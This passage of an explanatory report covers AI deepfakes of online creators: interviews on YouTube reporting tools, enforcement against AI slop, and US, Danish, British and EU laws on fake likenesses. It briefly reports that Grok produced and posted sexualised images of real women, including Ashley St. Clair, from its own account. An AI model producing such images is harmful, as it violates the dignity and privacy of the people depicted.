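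Removal procedures also depend on whether creators think reporting is worth the trouble. Zhong and colleagues interviewed 19 YouTube creators in the United States and Canada in March and April 2024. The interviews were about harassment in general, not AI fakes, and took place before likeness detection was available. The researchers had contacted 239 creators who appeared or gave their opinions in their own videos and had between 1,100 and 1.2 million subscribers, and 30 replied.

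Most of the 19 creators in the study thought reporting abuse to YouTube achieved little. One said "the button is just for decoration," which gave the study its title. Another had reported death threats and said YouTube did nothing. Creators often heard nothing after a report, or found that the material was still up. Some abuse used coded language that a reviewer would need to know already to recognize it. People YouTube banned could also open another account.

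Reporting could also be awkward. One creator using the mobile app had to switch to a web browser and sign in again. Others could not find a category that fitted the abuse. Many reported anyway because it made them feel better, and one compared it to stabbing a voodoo doll.

Several creators believed that YouTube acted much faster on copyright because its business depends on advertisers and other companies. One said YouTube would remove a video for containing 30 seconds of a copyrighted song but was very slow to act on harmful material. However, when someone reposted one creator's videos with the sound translated into another language, reports to YouTube failed, and the copies came down only after the creator threatened the uploader with legal action.

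A few participants disagreed with the general complaint. One said that most of their reports had succeeded. Another went to delete an abusive comment and found it already gone, probably because viewers had reported it. The interviews are good evidence of why creators lose faith in reporting, but they don't show how often YouTube acts or why. The group was small and mostly left-leaning, and it included nobody who had quit because of harassment.

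For everyday abuse, participants preferred tools they controlled themselves. YouTube can hold comments that contain chosen words until the creator approves them. One woman had to block the word "curry" because people kept using it in racist insults. Creators can also hide a user from their channel. Hidden users still see their own comments and don't realise that nobody else can, so they have less reason to open a new account. Most participants ignored abuse because a reply might encourage more of it, but one found that answering harassers publicly made them stop.

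Creators also took precautions outside YouTube's tools. They covered windows while filming, posted pictures from events only after leaving, and avoided using their real names. Some asked creators with larger audiences to help them get YouTube's attention. This was risky because those creators could later turn against them and had large followings.

These methods work less well against AI fakes. Ines can hide a man's comments on her own channel, but that has no effect on a fake advertisement on his channel. She needs YouTube to remove it, through the kind of procedure these creators distrust most. Likeness requests address one of their complaints, because YouTube emails the creator about the outcome. Participants had also asked for a way to explain a report in their own words and to reach a human.

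### When followers mean well

The creators also counted persistent attention from people who liked them as harassment. One creator had agreed to look at a paying supporter's work but warned him that it might take time. When the creator sent comments about three weeks later, the supporter was rude and told the creator never to contact him again.

Another creator had worked with a brand before it became controversial. A follower sent repeated messages demanding that the creator delete the post, then published an accusation when the creator blocked them. In two other cases, fans kept making romantic advances after getting no reply, and one tried to meet the creator at an event. One of the two creators felt unsafe, but neither thought the fan had meant to make them feel that way.

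Such followers are hard to deal with because creators depend on seeming friendly. Zhong and colleagues argue that firm boundaries can reduce a creator's growth and income, and that followers may treat a new boundary as a betrayal. Blocking is suitable for an abusive stranger, but few creators want to ban people who support them.

AI imitations add to this work, even when they are friendly. An admirer who sends a streamer an AI song in her voice may expect thanks. Even with a detection system, she has to decide whether to encourage him, explain why the song disturbs her, or say nothing and risk offending him.

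### Enforcement against the wrong people

Stricter rules on AI can also hurt people who don't use it. In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views as part of a campaign against mass-produced AI videos. By June, human creators who never appear on camera were complaining that the campaign was harming them too, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). They believed YouTube's recommendations now favoured videos with a visible host.

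Their complaint is plausible, because a narrated history video with stock pictures can look much like an AI-made one, even if someone spent weeks researching it. But a drop in views can have many causes, and the creators could not see how YouTube ranked their videos. The 16 closures are separate from the complaints and don't show that YouTube closed any human creator's channel by mistake.

YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seemed like AI slop, a common term for low-quality AI content. Critics doubted that viewers could judge this accurately and worried that Google would use the answers to train its video models. Viewers who mistake a human narrator for a synthetic voice could rate that person's video as slop.

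Mistaken labels are a similar problem for illustrators. In Gao and colleagues' study, 13 platforms automatically labelled content they believed was AI-generated, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, described how to appeal a wrong label. Medium, a site for written work, could permanently remove writers from its payment programme for breaking its rule against earning money from AI text, with no appeal. Enforcing that rule fairly depends on recognising AI writing reliably, which Gao and colleagues doubt anyone can do.

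Creators who don't show their faces, some because they have been harassed or fear it, are harder to deepfake. But likeness detection can do little for them, and viewers have less evidence that they are human. A creator who starts appearing on camera to reassure viewers also gives strangers the pictures they need to deepfake her.

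## What does the law offer against fake likenesses?

Suppose Ines, the imaginary streamer, finds a fake sexual video of herself and an advertisement in which her cloned voice recommends a casino. She may want the fakes removed, the maker punished, money for the damage, or a court order against further fakes. If a fake is sexual, US federal law now helps with removing it and punishing its maker. For the advertisement, she has to rely mainly on state law, because Congress has not passed either of two bills that would let her sue under federal law. She may also have a copyright claim if a fake contains her own footage or drawings.

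| What she wants | Main US law today | Against whom | How fast | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Take It Down Act, for sexual images only | Platforms | 48 hours after a valid request | Free |
| Punishment | Take It Down Act, state intimate-image laws, stalking laws | Whoever published the fake or harassed her | Months or years, if prosecutors take the case | Free, though she may have to testify |
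| Money | State publicity, privacy and defamation laws | Whoever used her likeness, if she can find them | Often years | Legal fees, which she can sometimes recover |
| An order to stop | Injunctions and protective orders | Anyone the court can reach | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Often free for a protective order, otherwise legal fees |

### Removal of sexual images

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). It gave platforms a year to set up a way for people to request removal of intimate images, real or AI-made, published without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026).

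Ines has to sign her request, show the platform where the video is, state her good-faith belief that she didn't consent to it, and give contact details. According to the National Law Review, the platform then has 48 hours to remove the video and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. The Act applies to identical copies, so if someone crops the video and posts it again, Ines may have to send another request. She also has to write separately to every site that carries it.

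The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure does not require the platform to send anyone's contact details to the other side, unlike the copyright procedure that exposed a *Minecraft* creator's address. But Ines can't sue a platform under the Act for missing the 48-hour deadline. She can only complain to the FTC, which can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the government. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC suggests that platforms give each request a number, which would help her prove when the 48 hours began.

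The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct. Many of the pictures that Grok made in the winter of 2025–26 showed women in bikinis or underwear, and most of those fall outside the Act.

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of warnings. Orrick reports that the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies on 11 May 2026 to remind them of the deadline, and on 20 May warned a dozen unnamed companies that they appeared to be breaking the law. In a template for its letters to nudification services, the FTC objects that they gave people no way to request removal, but adds that the letter is not a formal finding.

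### Does the Act invite false requests?

Critics say the Act is too easy to misuse. The person who posted the material has no right to contest the removal, and the requester doesn't have to swear that the request is true. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, but platforms that wrongly leave something up risk a large penalty, so one with thousands of requests and two days to answer them will probably delete anything doubtful. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," which added to these fears.

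Supporters reply that the Act covers only intimate images, so a platform can reject a politician's request to remove an unflattering speech. They also argue that victims can't wait for a dispute procedure, because strangers may copy a sexual fake hundreds of times in a day.

This reply is convincing for political criticism but less so for creators who publish their own sexual material. If a harasser poses as an OnlyFans creator and reports her real videos on another platform, the videos are plainly intimate, and the platform has to work out who sent the request and whether she consented. Requiring platforms to verify doubtful requests and offer a quick appeal to the person who posted the material would address most of the problem without delaying the first removal.

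### Punishing the publisher

The Take It Down Act also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. An AI-made image of an adult counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. Prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime, but the Act does not prohibit making and keeping one of an adult.

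Around the Act's first anniversary, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two people with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, lists celebrities, elected officials and the defendants' acquaintances among the victims. These are allegations, and the announcement reports no convictions.

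Ines can't make a prosecutor take her case. A fake of her that 300 people saw may have upset her as much as a fake of a famous actress upset the actress, but an office with few investigators will tend to prosecute people who posted thousands of images.

A creator would need a different law for a fake that isn't sexual. James Florence, who made chatbots that imitated a professor, pleaded guilty mainly to cyberstalking. Stalking laws usually require a pattern of behaviour, so they work better against a persistent harasser than against someone who posts one cruel video.

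### The Manhattan seizure

On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized the domain names of 12 websites under a court order. According to his office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), people under investigation had allegedly used AI to make sexual images and videos of about 1,200 real people, then published and sold them through the sites. Most of the victims were women with public roles, including social media influencers.

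The office called this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake sites. It must have meant the number of sites, because a single site that US authorities had seized in June reportedly showed far more people.

*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports Bragg's remark that the seizure happened only because a survivor reported finding images of herself. The seizure also benefited more than a thousand others, most of whom may never have contacted the police.

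Nobody had been charged when Bragg made the announcement, and he would not say whether charges were coming. Under the state law behind the seizure, publishing an intimate image is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in jail. Bragg also acknowledged that many similar sites were still running.

Seizing a domain name stops the address from leading to a site, but it does not delete the videos or the models that made them, and the owner can register another name. Bradbury (2026) also points out in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* that operators can move quickly. The District Attorney's office promised to watch for the sites' return under other names. Operators have to win back visitors and customers at each new address, so repeated seizures could make the business less profitable even if they never end it.

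### When the site or its owner is abroad

A US court can often seize a domain name even if the server and the owner are abroad, because American companies run some of the largest registries, including the one for .com. Arresting the owner requires help from the country where they live.

The June case shows that such help is possible. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (2026) thanks France for its part in the operation. SC Media's *U.S. seizes domains used to publish nonconsensual AI-generated nude images* reports that Italian police first alerted the Americans, and that French police arrested a 47-year-old man accused of being an administrator. The French investigation found 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. The man faces up to seven years in prison. The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy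 and France* (2026) credits the cybercrime treaty that the organisation oversees, which gave the three countries procedures for preserving and sharing evidence.

Three governments are unlikely to do as much over one fake of Ines. Her best hope against a foreign site may be the companies it depends on. The Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Treg Taylor Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Tech Companies* (2025) reports that 47 state attorneys general sent letters in August 2025 asking search engines and payment companies to do more against sexual deepfakes. The companies could ignore these requests.

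### Suing over the use of a face or voice

Ines's claim over the casino advertisement would normally rest on her right of publicity, which varies by state. In California, someone who knowingly uses a person's name, picture or voice to advertise without permission owes that person the greater of $750 or their actual losses, plus any profits from the use. New York's law covers advertising and trade, also protects people who aren't famous, and generally allows one year to sue.

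These laws are much more useful to a famous singer than to Ines. The court protected Bette Midler's distinctive and widely known voice after Ford's advertising agency deliberately imitated it to sell cars, and a jury awarded her $400,000. Her lawyers could show what advertisers would pay for a voice like hers. If Ines's sponsors pay her $300 to mention a product, her provable loss may be $300, and the case could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In California the losing side also pays the winner's legal fees, which could attract a lawyer to a strong case but makes a doubtful one risky to bring.

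Some states have begun to close part of this gap. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including from simulation. It also lets record companies take legal action on behalf of artists they have under contract.

Publicity rights are a poor fit for many kinds of harassment. The people who made fake clips of voice actors reading out their own addresses were not advertising or selling anything. Someone whose cloned voice is used for a racist speech may do better with a defamation claim, because listeners could believe she said it. If she counts as a public figure, she has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is usually hard to prove, but it should be easier against a person who made the recording with a voice generator.

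### What the court decided about Lovo

According to their lawsuit, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for anonymous clients on a freelance marketplace in 2019 and 2020. Lehrman received $1,200 and was told his recordings were for research. Sage received $400 for what she understood to be test scripts for radio advertisements. The clients worked for Lovo, a synthetic-voice company. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his own voice on a podcast about the dangers of AI.

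The July 2025 ruling that rejected most of their copyright claims let several others continue.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | The clients' messages about how they would use the recordings could form a binding agreement |
| New York's law on using a person's voice for trade | Proceeds | The law can cover a digital clone |
| New York's consumer protection laws | Proceeds | Customers could be misled about Lovo's right to sell the voices |
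| Federal law on false endorsement and advertising | Dismissed | The voices were the product itself and did not tell customers who had made it |
| Copyright | Mostly dismissed | A clone's new speech is not a copy of a recording, though a claim over Sage's actual recordings could continue |

The judge decided only that the surviving claims were legally possible. Lehrman and Sage still had to prove them.

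The ruling is encouraging for little-known performers, because the publicity claim survived without proof that either actor was famous. But the actors had some unusual advantages. They knew which company to sue, it was selling the voices openly, and they had written messages about what it could do with the recordings. Ines would have no promise to enforce against a stranger who cloned her from her streams.

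### Why she usually can't sue the platform

The person who posted a fake may be anonymous or have no money, so Ines might prefer to sue the website. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

Courts disagree about whether state publicity rights count as intellectual property for this purpose. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2007 that only federal rights count. The one that covers Pennsylvania ruled in 2021 that a newscaster could use her state's publicity law against Facebook over advertisements containing her photograph. Ines's chances could therefore depend on where she can sue.

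Section 230 gives a company weaker protection when its own AI makes the fake, because the law covers material that someone else provided. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over pictures Grok made of her. xAI can argue that users requested the pictures, but Grok produced and posted them from its own account, which looks much less like hosting someone else's material.

### The DEFIANCE Act is still a bill

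Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to sexual deepfakes. A victim could sue someone who knowingly disclosed a fake, or who made or kept one intending to disclose it, and could recover $150,000 without proving a financial loss. The amount would rise to $250,000 if the fake was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Victims would have ten years to sue and could ask the court to keep their names private.

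These amounts would make it much easier for a small creator to find a lawyer, provided that the defendant could pay.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives the same day, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. In February, victims and celebrities went to Washington to ask for a vote, according to Hoodline's *DC Power Players Turn Up Heat On DEFIANCE Act* (2026). Prediction Hunt's *Defiance Act Falls to 40% Despite Unanimous Senate Passage* reports that the bill had stalled by June, though it had no organised opposition. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

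### What the NO FAKES Act would change

The NO FAKES Act, also a bill, would give everyone a federal right to control highly realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, so it would cover the casino advertisement as well as the sexual video. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The blocked bill was evidently NO FAKES, since the Senate had already passed DEFIANCE.

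Under the text that the U.S. congressional committee approved, an individual who published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. If one person posted ten fake advertisements, Ines could claim $50,000 without proving that she had lost a sponsor. If she won, the court would also order the defendant to pay her legal fees. A company that isn't an online platform would owe at least $25,000 per work, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000. Labelling the fake as AI-made would not be a defence.

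After a valid notice, a platform would have to remove the replica as soon as practically possible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to use digital fingerprints to find and remove later uploads of the same file. That would spare Ines some of the repeated requests she has to make now. The bill would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so that section would not give platforms immunity from claims under the bill.

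The bill would also cover tools designed mainly to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual". That seems to include a LoRA file trained to imitate one streamer, but it may not include a nudification app that works on anyone's photograph. The bill protects the makers of general tools from liability for what users do with them.

To find an anonymous poster, Ines could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the account's owner. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was correct. At present, she would normally have to sue an unnamed person and persuade a judge to let her demand the records, which is slow and expensive.

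### Objections to NO FAKES

A stalker could try to use the same subpoena to identify a creator who performs under a false name. He would have to swear that he wanted the information only to protect his rights, but a stalker may be willing to lie. A person who contests a removal would have to give the complainant an address and telephone number, which creates the same danger as in copyright disputes. They would also have to sign the objection in front of a notary, which copyright disputes don't require.

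The bill has stronger penalties for false notices than copyright law does. Someone who knowingly misrepresented a material fact would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applied would count as knowing misrepresentation. The same penalty would apply to false objections, and it may deter an honest comedian more than an anonymous harasser with no assets.

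The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the platform restores the material if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. The committee's text is weaker, because it sets out what happens if the platform "opts to" restore it. A comedian could complete all the paperwork and the platform could still decline to restore a lawful sketch.

Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship and fail to target the real privacy harms. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, told Roll Call that platforms would have a financial reason to remove too much content. YouTube and TikTok nevertheless support the bill, as does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union's open letter supporting it had more than 16,000 signatures.

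The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, except when the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. The US Constitution would protect much of this speech anyway. A realistic sketch that makes fun of Ines's jokes should be lawful, and a sincere-looking casino advertisement should not, but a platform reviewer has to tell them apart quickly. The company risks losing money only if it leaves up an unlawful replica, so the critics are right that it has an incentive to remove too much. Requiring platforms to restore a post if an objection to its removal goes unanswered, and letting a judge check requests to identify someone, would reduce the danger to lawful speech without taking away Ines's right to sue.

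### Orders to stop

Ines may care more about making the person stop than about money. If she knows who is harassing her, she can ask a state court for a protective order. Judges can often grant a temporary one within days, and breaking it can lead to arrest. In a publicity or privacy case, she can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop using her likeness. Judges are more cautious about banning speech before a trial because the ban might cover lawful speech.

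Government lawyers can also seek injunctions on behalf of residents. San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unreachable from California. The City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that one company, Briver LLC, had accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and would pay $100,000. The victims did not have to pay for the case. In ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, Chiu described a large part of the work, identifying people and companies that had concealed who they were, which Ines could hardly have done herself.

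### Denmark, Britain and the European Union

Outside the US, the main new laws take three different approaches.

| Place | What the law does | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Gives people control over realistic imitations of their face and voice | The government's proposal set a start date of 31 March 2026 |
| England and Wales | Makes it a crime to create a sexual fake of an adult, or ask someone else to | In force since 6 February 2026 |
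| European Union | Requires labels on deepfakes | Applies from 2 August 2026 |

The Danish government proposed putting its new protection in copyright law. People could demand the removal of a realistic imitation shared without their consent, and seek compensation under ordinary Danish rules. The protection would last for 50 years after death and exempt parody and satire. It would suit Ines's casino advertisement well, because she would not have to be famous or prove that the fake was sexual. *Yes, But Not Always* describes the change as already made, but a creator should confirm that the provisions are in force before relying on them. They would apply only in Denmark, so a Danish streamer would still have trouble stopping an impostor in Brazil.

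Britain's offence covers making an image, even if the maker never shares it. It is also broader than the Take It Down Act because its definition of an intimate image includes people shown in underwear. Sharing such images, including fakes, had already been a crime since January 2024. Making them is hard to prove in practice because police may never learn about a picture on someone's own computer.

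The EU's AI Act requires companies that make generators to mark the output in a way that software can detect, and it requires professional users to disclose deepfakes. Works that are clearly artistic or satirical need only a less intrusive notice. These labelling rules don't give Ines a right to have anything removed. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose anything, so many harassers are exempt.

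Other EU rules deal with sexual fakes more directly. Member states have until June 2027 to criminalize sharing them when doing so is likely to cause serious harm. The EU has also agreed to ban nudification apps, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the ban will start in December 2026.
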